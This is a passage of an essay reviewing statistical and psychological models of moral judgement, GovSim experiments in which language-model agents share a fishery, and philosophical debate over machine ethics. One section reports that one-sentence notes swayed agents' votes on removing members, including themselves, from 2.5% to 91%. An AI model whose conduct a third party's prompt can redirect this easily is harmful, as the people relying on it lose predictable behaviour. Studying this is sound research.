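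Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 visitors and drew samples of 4 to 128 visitors. They fitted the model to eight decisions per visitor and predicted the other five. They also tried three simpler models: one with the same weights on characters for everyone, one with the same weights on concepts for everyone, and one with separate weights for each visitor but no group norm. The full model's accuracy kept improving as the sample grew, and comparisons with the simpler models showed gains from the abstract concepts, the individual weights and the group norm.

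This is evidence that the added structure helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that people think in these concepts. The largest sample supplied only 1,024 decisions for fitting, and a model with fewer weights to estimate has an advantage in small samples whether or not people think in its concepts. Kim and colleagues credit the gain from the concepts to "abstraction and dimension reduction" together.

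The only evidence about how people reached their decisions came from response times. Among 1,727 American visitors, decisions took longer when the model put the chance of swerving close to 50%, as we would expect if people weigh the two outcomes against each other. But any accurate model would presumably identify the same close cases, so the timing doesn't show that people add up weights the way this model does.

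### How much depends on the assumptions

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the same kind of model to a German laboratory study. Participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes with different people in them. The model predicted 82% of their choices. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when Sivill also used participants' answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. In this version, each participant's expected weights were halfway between the group norm and that participant's stated beliefs.

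So knowing people's principles seems to help. However, participants answered the questions after driving, and some may have stated principles that matched what they had just done. Accuracy also varied a good deal between parts of the data.

Sivill also found that the model predicted better when it allowed people to differ more widely from the group norm. In a test on 20 more varied dilemmas, on topics from coma patients to bear attacks, accuracy rose as Sivill used more concepts to describe the dilemmas, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven concepts, the fitting procedure failed. A theory of abstract principles is much easier to apply when someone has already listed the principles, as the Moral Machine's designers in effect had.

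In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) questioned the assumption that the weights people give to moral factors are normally distributed. Suppose most people care little whether pedestrians are crossing legally, but a few care enormously. The weights are then skewed, and a model that assumes a symmetrical distribution will misestimate them for both groups. They simulated one population with normally distributed weights and five with varying degrees of skew, all with the same averages. They then compared the hierarchical model with a neural network, which learns to predict decisions from descriptions of dilemmas without any assumptions about weights.

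Even when given the true averages and covariances, the hierarchical model did worse than the network when the weights were skewed. The network used no information about the individual whose choice it was predicting, and fine-tuning it on eight of that person's answers made no significant difference. But the hierarchical model always beat a version that used only the individual's answers, so making an assumption about the group helped even when the assumption was wrong.

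The simulated participants made their decisions using Kim and colleagues' formula, so the test cannot show whether real people decide by adding up weights. It can show what happens when one assumption of that model is false.

### Using a statistical model to correct a theory

The Moral Machine recorded enough human decisions to train a neural network. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million of these decisions, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They wanted a theory that people could understand and that predicted as well as a neural network.

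Their starting theory had 22 weights: 20 for the values of the characters, one penalty for a group that the car would have to swerve to save, and one penalty for a group crossing illegally. This theory predicted better than a network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on small samples, but the network did better on large ones, so people's decisions contained regularities the theory had missed.

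Researchers usually look for such regularities in the cases where theory and data disagree most. But when there are many cases, the largest disagreements are often due to chance. Suppose 70% of people would make a certain choice and 100 visitors see each dilemma. The recorded share will typically be off by four or five percentage points, but among 10,000 such dilemmas the worst will be off by about 18 points.

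The largest disagreement in the real data came from a dilemma in which more than 99% of 649 visitors had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of visitors chose to kill the people. Chance could hardly explain this difference, so the record was presumably wrong for some other reason, and revising the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

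Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's predictions instead of with the data. In the dog-and-cats case, the network predicted 17% and the theory 12%, so the theory did not need to be changed. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better theory could have avoided.

The gap between a theory's predictions and the data reflects both the theory's error and noise in the data. Comparing the theory with the network instead replaces that noise with the network's own error. The network is the better guide to the theory's error once it has learned from enough decisions for its own errors to matter less than the noise. Nobody can observe that point directly, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached it when the network began to predict better than the theory.

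In the dilemmas with the largest remaining gaps, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of visitors would let the person die, the network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%.

An example with invented numbers shows what had gone wrong. Suppose the theory assigns 1.0 to a person and 0.2 to a dog, then subtracts 0.6 from a group that is crossing illegally and 0.5 from a group that the car must swerve to save. If both deductions apply to the person, the person's total is −0.1 and the dog's is 0.2, so the theory predicts that only 43% of visitors will save the person. But visitors seem to follow a rule that people come before animals. Adding 1.5 to the human side whenever the choice is between people and animals raises the prediction to 77%.

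Agrawal and colleagues added that rule and five similar ones, for contrasts such as young against old, and then repeated the whole procedure. Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's path. They tested each version on decisions they had not used for fitting:

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
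|---|---|
| Only the two penalties | 63.0% |
| Only the characters' values | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| After round 1 | 76.0% |
| After rounds 2 and 3 | 76.4% |
| After round 4 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Because people disagree, even a model that always predicted the choice most visitors made in each dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time. This limit is somewhat too high, since Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same decisions the model was meant to predict. The final theory is therefore close to the best possible with these data, and it matches the network's accuracy while remaining readable.

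The theory did not beat the network, however, and it caught up only because the network's predictions revealed what it was missing. Some of what the theory gained may also reflect the website's design, since the six contrasts added in the first round were the ones that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the accidents. A visitor who sees three young people on one side and three old people on the other will notice age, but might not give it the same importance on a street where pedestrians aren't grouped by age.

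### What the corrected theory found

The later rounds suggested three subtler patterns. Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about them and tested these on new participants. In one experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human. They saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than other humans, a statistically significant difference in all 18 comparisons. Participants apparently applied the rule that people come before animals less strongly to criminals.

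Participants also excused children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. The results showed three of the four differences the researchers had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight cases where they had predicted none. A third experiment used crossings without a signal, and all eight predictions were correct. When the car was heading for a man or an overweight person, participants treated that pedestrian almost like someone who had crossed illegally. They gave women and athletes in the same position the benefit of the doubt.

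These patterns are real discoveries about moral judgement, and a model that includes them predicts people's judgements better. But it would not obviously make a self-driving car behave better. A car that followed the first pattern would be more likely to kill a man to save a dog if the man had a criminal record. The advantage of the readable theory is that an engineer can see the exception for criminals and delete it, whereas in the network the same tendency is spread over thousands of numbers.

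### Rules of thumb

A theory can predict well without describing how anybody thinks. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to model how people think when they decide who should receive a kidney. People who make these decisions report using rules of thumb. Some care only whether a patient has any dependents, so that one child counts as much as four. Others count the features that favour each patient and choose whoever has more.

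The researchers' model works in two stages. It first converts each feature into a score, and then combines the scores. The probability of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 is

σ( Σ [*h*ᵢ(*x*₁ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*x*₂ᵢ)] )

where *x*₁ᵢ and *x*₂ᵢ are the two patients' values on feature *i*, *h*ᵢ is a curve that the model learns for that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. In logistic regression, the standard statistical method, every curve is a straight line. Suppose two patients differ only in that one has a single dependent and the other has three. If dependents count in a patient's favour at all, logistic regression has to prefer the patient with three. A curve that jumps between zero and one and is flat afterwards makes the choice a toss-up, as it would be for someone who asks only whether a patient has dependents. The curve for one feature can also change with the value of another.

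Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms, including that the order in which the patients appear should not affect the choice. People sometimes violate such axioms, so the researchers acknowledge that their model may describe how someone would ideally like to decide rather than how they do.

They fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on decisions it had not seen. The average accuracies were:

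| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model and logistic regression perform almost equally well on real people. The two-stage model is clearly better only for the simulated people, whom the researchers programmed to use rules of thumb. This shows that the method can recover such rules where they exist, but not how many real people follow them.

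The case for the model rests more on what it shows about how people decide. For one participant, it was right 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%, but it also indicated that she cared about how much longer a patient would live only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression can't represent a condition like that. She could endorse the rule if she recognised it, or ask for a different one if it appalled her. Cousins and colleagues say that they still need user studies to find out whether people understand and trust these models. It would also help to test the models on patients for whom their predictions differ, such as the pair with one and three dependents, because average accuracy mostly reflects the easy cases.

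### Sharing a lake

To test conduct, researchers need a situation where some outcomes are plainly worse than others, whatever people say about them. A shared fishery is one example, because everyone who depends on it loses if it collapses.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, created GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses for good.

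Five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each takes 12, only 40 tons remain, and they double to 80. A second catch of the same size leaves 20 tons, which double to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this scenario and two others with the same mathematics, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Most groups collapsed quickly. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group of four, that figure fell to 33.3%.

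The researchers then tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a specific amount, which they supplied. Excluding two cases in which groups already lasted the full year, average survival rose by four months.

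Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and added newer models. These are some of their average survival times, in months:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
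| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Curvo and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the sentence, but in their own figures it did better. They ran each of the original setups only three times, but several differences are too large to attribute to chance. The sentence helped models of middling ability survive, but it didn't improve the survival of the weakest models, and the strongest survived without it.

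### Moral reasoning or arithmetic

The sentence that drew on moral psychology also told the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models could not work out, so the psychology may not explain why they behaved better. Piatti and colleagues found that how long a model's groups survived was closely related to how well the model did on separate tests of understanding the lake and calculating its limit. The number would also have been useful to an agent that wanted only to catch as many fish as possible over the year.

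GPT-4o's results in the replication support this reading. Its groups survived the full year with or without the sentence, but without it they fished too cautiously. Adding the sentence raised each agent's average catch over the year from about 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120. One would expect agents to catch more fish if the sentence gave them a reliable figure for the limit, but not if it only appealed to restraint.

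How the scenario was described also made a large difference. Curvo and colleagues kept the fishery's mathematics but changed the setting to a shared house where housemates must spend effort removing rubbish that piles up. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which had ruined the lake within two months, now lasted the full 12 months without any universalization sentence. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as real housemates do, which they had not done in the fishery. Good conduct may therefore depend on whether the setting resembles something in the training text.

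The replication also bears on Pereira and Santos's hope that a few agents of the right kind could lead a population to cooperate. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the full year, because the GPT-4o-mini agent, which fished heavily at first, cut its catch after the others talked to it. Groups with three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 6.3 months on average, and groups with one and four lasted 1.3. By the time the cooperative minority could speak, the others had already taken too much. This suggests that a small minority needs time to influence the others as well as a good example to set, although these agents persuade each other in words and those in Pereira and Santos's model do not.

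### When there isn't enough for everyone

The problem persists in newer models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent must obtain seven units of fish a round or draw on its savings, and an agent that can't do either drops out permanently. When the lake could easily feed all five agents, 52.5% of groups reached the end without anyone starving. This standard is stricter than the original, so the figure is not comparable with GPT-4o's.

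Some groups could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. In the abundant lake, the figure for these groups was 75.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five, only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation, compared with none of the groups without them.

Two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the agents reasoned at greater length before acting, all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. When the group instead started with a shared reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by redistributing it. Most people would surely prefer the conduct of the groups that didn't expel anyone, a difference the success rate doesn't measure, though those groups had a resource that the others lacked.

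The agents' willingness to make sacrifices was also easy to manipulate. Rehm showed them the same law for removing a member, with different short notes attached. Depending on the note, between 2.5% and 91% of agents voted for their own removal. In another test, agents approved a removal 8% of the time if the ballot named the member who would go, and 55% if the removal would happen in a later crisis. A well-chosen prompt can improve an agent whose conduct changes this much with one sentence, but someone else's prompt can undo the improvement just as easily. This is a reason to doubt that the universalization sentence gives a model a lasting moral capacity.

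### Combining the approaches

The prediction studies suggest that the two approaches are complementary more than that one is better. A flexible statistical model is good at finding regularities in a large dataset, and a psychological theory is good at stating them in terms that people can examine. Scientific regret minimization uses the statistical model for the first task and the psychological theory for the second.

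Kim and colleagues see their model as a natural complement to the voting system for cars. A hierarchical model could improve that system's rough estimates of each voter's weights by using data from similar voters, and the voting system could then combine the results. But this would also pull the estimates for unusual voters towards the group norm, so a minority's views could lose some of their distinctiveness before the system combines the votes.

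Sivill proposes adding ethical or legal rules, such as the German guidelines for automated driving. An engineer could fit a readable theory to people's decisions, have the public or a regulator inspect it, and remove whatever the rules forbid. This would remove the weight for age and, presumably, the exception for criminals. Psychology and statistics would both contribute to the result, but the decision about what to remove would come from the ethical or legal rules.

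### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test of prediction would compare a statistical and a psychological model on the same people's judgments of the same cases, with the same amount of training data. It would repeat the comparison with different amounts of data, since built-in theory helps most when data are scarce. It would also test both models on new kinds of case. After training on judgments about brake failures, both might predict other such judgments equally well, but a psychological model that captured how people think should do better when the dilemma changes to a shortage of ventilators or a broken promise.

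None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. Kim and colleagues compared their model with simpler versions of itself, and Wiedeman and colleagues used simulated people. Agrawal and colleagues tested on held-out decisions about the same kind of accident they had used for fitting, and Cousins and colleagues likewise tested on held-out choices between the same kind of patient.

The simulations of cooperation need a different test, because they predict how people change their behaviour rather than what they judge to be right. Their predictions depend heavily on whether people copy those who do better or reason from their own payoffs. In Pereira and Santos's group project, these two rules sometimes lead to opposite choices. An experimenter could set up a case where non-contributors earn more than contributors, but where a non-contributor would have earned even more by contributing.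 The experimenter would then show all three figures to a participant who hadn't contributed. She will keep her money if she imitates success, but start to contribute if she reasons from her own payoffs. Repeating this with many people and different figures would show which rule most of them follow, and whether each person follows it consistently.

To test whether psychology improves conduct, researchers could run GovSim with the same language model and give it one of four sentences: a question about what would happen if everybody took more than the limit, a report of how much most people think it acceptable to take, a statement of the limit with no moral content, or something irrelevant. A statistical model of moral judgement would supply the second. The researchers should decide in advance how to score survival, equality and the treatment of members, and should include greedy newcomers and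 lakes whose limit changes without notice. If stating the limit worked as well as the moral question, the agents had been failing at the arithmetic. If the moral question still helped after the stated limit had become wrong, the agents would have learned to work out for themselves what happens when everyone does the same.

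## Should human limits bind a machine, and does stable cooperation show what is right?

Pereira and colleagues' case against statistical models depends on the claims that the limits of human agents should matter to a machine and that behaviour which proves stable under those limits has some moral standing. No test of prediction or conduct can check these claims, because every such test already relies on some standard, such as matching most people's answers or keeping a lake stocked with fish.

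### What morality can ask of people

If "ought" implies "can", a lifeguard has no duty to reach a swimmer a kilometre away in ten seconds. In *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991), the philosopher Owen Flanagan extended this idea from single acts to whole moral theories. His principle of minimal psychological realism, quoted in the First Things review *The Complexities of Morality*, requires that the character, decision processing and behaviour a theory prescribes be possible, or seem possible, "for creatures like us". A theory that required parents to care no more about their own children than about strangers' would probably fail this test.

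The reviewer doubts that the principle achieves much, since hardly any moral teacher has thought his own ideal impossible for everyone. He adds that Christianity teaches that people should be perfect and that nobody is. The second objection is more serious because it suggests that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it.

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, goes further than Flanagan. He is a psychologist who studies how people decide with limited time and information, and he argues that much moral behaviour comes from heuristics, which are shortcuts that ignore some of the available information and don't look for the best possible option. The alternative is to maximise expected value. For each option, one multiplies the value *x* of every possible consequence by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

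EV = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

This requires a complete list of consequences with known probabilities. People have such a list only in what Gigerenzer calls "small worlds", like gambles and trolley problems.

Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it detects a shape ahead that is either an empty box or two people. If it stays in its lane, it kills two people or nobody. If it swerves into a barrier, its passenger has a 30% chance of dying. If *p* is the probability that the shape is two people, staying causes an expected 2*p* deaths and swerving causes 0.3, so staying is better if *p* is below 15%. If nobody can estimate *p*, this calculation can't determine which option is better.

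One heuristic for such cases, which Gigerenzer takes from the decision theorist Jimmy Savage, is minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, staying kills two people and swerving kills one, so the car swerves. But it would also swerve for every cardboard box on the road, and would kill many passengers by doing so. This fits Gigerenzer's view that how good a heuristic is depends on the environment.

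Limits on calculation need not change what makes an act right. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* defines the right act as the one with the best consequences. It treats maxims, which are moral rules that give way in precisely described circumstances, as approximations to that standard. A person and a machine could then share the standard but follow different maxims, because their limits differ.

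Gigerenzer rejects maximisation even as an ideal to approximate. He cites the economic theory of the second best, which says that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Suppose an ideal car would predict how pedestrians react and take whichever path harms the fewest. A real car that can't predict their reactions, but copies the rest of the calculation, might swerve into a gap just as they run into it, when braking in a straight line would have been safer.

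That is a good reason not to imitate the ideal procedure. But saying that braking would have been safer still requires a measure of better and worse, and the car's limits don't provide one. Gigerenzer himself offers a descriptive theory "with prescriptive consequences", and in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008) he wrote that heuristics "are not normative ideals".

### A machine's limits

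Human limits often serve as excuses, but a self-driving car does not have the same limits. Most people would forgive a driver who swerved by reflex and hit a cyclist, since nobody can deliberate in half a second. A car that makes the same movement may be carrying out a decision that its makers had months to consider.

Self-driving cars also have limits. In 2018 one killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle in the street. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the system apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. A rule about whether to spare jaywalkers is useless to a car that can't recognise one. A rule that puts doctors before criminals is even less practical, because cameras can't detect whether someone has a criminal record. Since "ought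 implies can", a car can't be required to act on several of the Moral Machine's features, whether or not they are fair.

Gigerenzer distinguishes limits in the mind, such as poor memory, from limits in the world, such as unreliable samples of information. A faster computer helps with memory but won't reveal what is behind a parked van. So machines need shortcuts too, though a car with radar may need different ones from a human driver.

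A car's makers also choose some of its limits. If it can't tell a pedestrian from a bicycle, they can improve it or keep it off public roads, so they may have no defence even if the car could not have done otherwise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, point out that people usually deal with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers, or by restricting where they are used, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres, rather than by giving them moral reasoning.

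Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish a machine in a morally charged situation from one to which people have delegated a moral role. Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator of a possible heart attack. Lives depend on the system, but the operator decides what to do. A car without brakes can't pass the decision to anyone in time, although better brakes would make the situation rarer.

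### The limits of the people around it

However capable a car is, it has to act among people with human limits. LaCroix notes that human reactions are too slow to help with a split-second moral decision. "Ought implies can" therefore counts against returning control to the driver just before a crash, which a manufacturer might be tempted to do so that a person makes the moral choice. The driver would have a duty that nobody could carry out.

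Pedestrians can't predict which way a car will go if it weighs 23 features to decide. Such a car might therefore kill more people overall than one that always brakes in its lane, even if it makes the better choice in each accident considered separately. Here human limits constrain the machine's rule even though the machine doesn't share them.

However, what people cannot do differs from what they will not do. The survey participants who approved of self-sacrificing cars but preferred not to buy one were unwilling rather than unable. A designer may have to take this into account, since a car can't save anyone if nobody buys it. But a rule isn't right just because it accommodates people's unwillingness. If customers refused to buy cars that gave homeless pedestrians equal protection, those pedestrians would still have as strong a claim to it as before.

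Pereira and colleagues suggest that designers might give future artificial agents guilt, to bring their behaviour into line with human expectations. This argument depends on the psychology of the people around the machine, so it would hold even if the machine had no temptation to defect. But guilt works in their simulations because the guilty agent loses something. A car loses nothing by apologising, so its apology would be a sign of remorse only if somebody, perhaps the manufacturer, paid each time. The apology could also mislead people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that merely calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them.

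### Dilemmas without an answer key

A designer can't work out what a machine should do just from knowing what people and machines can do. Proponents of the statistical approach look for the answer in recorded judgements, but LaCroix objects to using such records to test whether a machine is ethical.

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a way of measuring performance on it. If researchers use the Moral Machine as a benchmark, the "correct" answer for each accident is whatever most visitors preferred, so the score measures agreement with a survey. LaCroix says that researchers who call this score a measure of ethics are using survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

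He argues that this misunderstands what moral dilemmas are for. Foot used the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. A philosopher changes one detail at a time until people's intuitions change, then looks for a principle that explains why. The conclusion is that if your intuitions follow this pattern, this principle explains them. On this account, the exercise was never meant to establish what the bystander should do.

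LaCroix also says that dilemmas have no right answer by design, but a problem can be hard by design and still have an answer. Sparrow, who is equally sceptical of ethical machines, says in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) that a dilemma is a case where we don't know what to do, and that struggling with it would make no sense if every answer were equally good. Still, the objection to benchmarks needs only the weaker premise that nobody has an agreed set of answers. If 90% of labellers called a photograph of a cat a dog, we could check their answer against the cat itself, but we have no similar way to check a majority's verdict on the footbridge dilemma.

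LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could serve as a test if philosophers had established which moral theory was correct. If it were utilitarianism, for example, one could check whether a machine applied it properly. He also considers the reply that there are no objective moral facts, in which case social acceptability may be the closest thing to a measure of ethics. He grants this, but says researchers often present the measure as something more. Noothigattu and colleagues mostly avoid this fault, because they say they are looking for a decision society would accept.

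The objection doesn't apply to studies that only try to predict or explain what people think. Kim and colleagues could fairly test their model on Moral Machine decisions because it was meant to predict them. Pereira and Saptawijaya's double-effect test is even closer to how LaCroix thinks dilemmas should be used, since it offers a principle that would explain why people treat the switch and footbridge cases differently. But matching all six trolley verdicts doesn't show that the doctrine is true, any more than a high score on the Moral Machine shows that a car is ethical.

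### Delphi and the average view

Delphi, which gives verdicts on everyday situations, raises the same problem more sharply because it words its answers as moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi's developers call it a model of "descriptive ethics", which represents what people think without endorsing it. The developers' website also warned that its outputs "should not be used for advice for humans".

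Talat and colleagues reply that a system that makes moral judgements can't avoid being normative, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. They are right about Delphi's wording, since it answered "you shouldn't" to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" when it could have reported what share of people disapproved. But their general claim is too strong. An election forecaster predicts votes without telling anyone how to vote, and a model can predict moral judgements in the same way. The prediction becomes a prescription when someone presents it as advice or builds it into a machine that acts. The Moral Machine's creators can therefore defend their work as descriptive, but a company that puts the voting system in a car can't.

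Talat and colleagues also call it a category error to average moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true figure. The crowd could be right because the ox had an actual weight, which anyone could check with a scale. There is no similar way to check a moral judgement. An average of moral judgements often reflects the majority's view, and Talat and colleagues note that in parts of Europe the majority is prejudiced against Roma people.

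These two points are hard to combine. If morality has no right or wrong answers, it is unclear how the prejudiced majority can be mistaken. Talat and colleagues seem to mean that some moral views are better than others, and that people find the better ones through argument and dissent. A survey gives a prejudice the same weight as a considered objection to it, whereas in a debate each side has to answer the other. Talat and colleagues call a model built from existing judgements "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object.

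The strongest defence of the statistical approach is that a fair procedure can give authority to a decision even if the majority is wrong. A legislature can have the right to pass a mistaken law, and a public vote could give a car maker the right to install a mistaken rule. But that authority comes from the debate, the vote and the chance to repeal the law, so the defence is weaker where these are missing. A model could still do the counting for such a vote, provided that people knew what they were voting on and could later change the result. The vote would entitle the company to use the rule, but it would not show that the rule was right.

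People also need someone to hold responsible. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi combines many paid workers' judgements into verdicts that none of the workers gave or can control. Sparrow illustrates the problem with Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his father or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows the advice, and sleeps soundly. Nobody would criticise him for using an app to calculate his mortgage, but Sparrow thinks that he has hardly faced this decision. Any regret he later feels will be about his own choice, not the app's.

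Sparrow's argument would apply equally if the app simulated guilt or a fair bargain. It is less decisive for cars, because nobody has time to face the decision when it arises. But it still suggests that the people who choose the car's rule should answer for it themselves, rather than say that the public or a simulation decided.

### Why a strategy that spreads might be wrong

Evolutionary models also leave a gap between "is" and "ought". A strategy succeeds in the simulations by spreading, which does not show that it is fair or kind.

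Pereira and colleagues' own results illustrate the difference between a strategy that spreads and one that is right. In their model of agreements, the most successful agents took revenge and cheated after a mistake, and insincere apologisers took over when apologising required little sacrifice. If spreading showed that a strategy was right, it would be right to apologise insincerely whenever doing so required little sacrifice.

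Pereira and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They write that only a "strict ethics" of costly apologies can prevent such outbreaks, so they must be judging the outcome by how much people cooperate and benefit. This standard is more reasonable, but it comes from the researchers, not the simulation, which ran the same way whether honest agents or cheats won.

Stability doesn't provide a standard for what is right either. Pereira and colleagues mention predators and prey, whose numbers can stay in balance without any altruism. That balance lasts even though prey are still being eaten. In the group project that Pereira and Santos modelled, cooperation is stable when exactly three of the six members contribute. Every member would be better off if all six did, but that arrangement wouldn't last.

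Pereira and colleagues' objection to consensus also applies to their own method. A strategy that has spread through a population is what most of its members do, so a stable population has a consensus in behaviour.

### Cooperation as the purpose of morality

The best reply is that the purpose of morality is cooperation. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong, in *Naturalizing Ethics*, argue that morality developed to harmonise the interests of people who depend on each other, as well as to shape character and show what makes a life worthwhile. On this view, moral norms work like practical advice: "If you want to secure social cooperation, then you ought to __." Researchers can study which norms secure cooperation, just as engineers study which bridges stay up.

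Flanagan and colleagues accept David Hume's point that no set of facts alone implies an "ought". They say that sensible naturalists, who base ethics on what we know of the natural world, recommend moral norms as reasonable given human needs and aims, and don't claim to prove them from facts. Since nearly everyone wants peace, security and friendship, advice about how to get them has some force even for a person who would rather ignore it.

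This closes much of the gap for people, but less of it for machines. Flanagan and colleagues say that these aims belong to *Homo sapiens* and don't bind every rational being. A car doesn't want friendship, so the advice applies to the people who build and regulate it, as it probably should. A designer therefore doesn't need to copy human psychology into the car to have a reason to make it cooperative.

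The reply still depends on who is cooperating. The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma may cooperate at their victim's expense, and slave owners can cooperate well among themselves. Flanagan and colleagues say that a community's apparent health must not rest on practices such as slavery or racism, which can go unnoticed for some time. They reject these practices partly because such a society may collapse, but also because the practices keep people from flourishing, so they too judge cooperation by a further standard.

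Mutual benefit may be an easier standard to defend. If an arrangement leaves everyone better off, including people outside the group, it is hard to see who could object. This standard does not support the suspects' silence if it harms a victim, but it does support all six members contributing to the group project. The payoff table already shows the mutual benefit. A simulation adds information about whether the arrangement could last among agents who make mistakes and copy each other, which applies "ought implies can" to a whole population. It can show that a rule is too demanding for people, but a rule that passes this test may still be a bad one.

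### Whether a fair bargain does better

Contractualist models take mutual benefit as the standard from the start, so they don't have to infer what people ought to do from which strategies succeed. In an imagined bargain, a slave could reject an arrangement that had lasted for centuries, and people could agree on a rule that no existing population follows.

The result of a bargain depends on what each side would have without an agreement. Suppose a landowner and a labourer can produce a harvest worth 10 together. Without an agreement, the landowner has other income worth 6 and the labourer has nothing. Nash's account of bargaining gives the landowner 8 and the labourer 2. If neither had other income, each would get 5. Both bargains benefit both people, but the unequal one also reflects the landowner's stronger position. If the landowner's income came from land he had stolen from the labourer,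 few people would call the bargain fair.

Levine and colleagues could exclude that case because they don't count coerced agreements, but they would first have to make the moral judgement that the land wasn't his. Contractualism is also hard to apply to those who can't bargain, such as infants and the Moral Machine's dogs, unless someone speaks for them. It is still better than an appeal to stability because its moral premises are explicit, so people can dispute them. Those premises don't come from psychology, and people would have to supply them to a machine that simulated the bargain.

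### From cooperation to the choice of victims

The agents in the simulations can recover from a bad round by retaliating, accepting an apology or finding a better partner, and their strategies succeed or fail over many encounters. The models explain how people keep a beneficial arrangement going, but a pedestrian killed by a car suffers a loss that no later encounter can make up for.

Research on cooperation still matters for the rules that people live with before a crash. A simulation with realistic payoffs could suggest whether a rule that spares careless pedestrians would last once people had adjusted to it. If it wouldn't, a designer would have good reason to drop it.

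Several rules might survive, however. In the brake-failure case that opened the dispute, three elderly pedestrians are crossing against the signal and three people are riding in the car, so three die either way. Under a rule that protects whoever is obeying the law, the car would stay on course. Under a rule that protects people outside the car, because passengers accept some risk by riding in it, the car would swerve. Even if people obeyed the signals and bought the cars equally often under both rules, the designer would still have to decide whether crossing on red weakens a person's claim to be spared more than choosing to ride in the car does, and no payoff in the simulation represents either claim.
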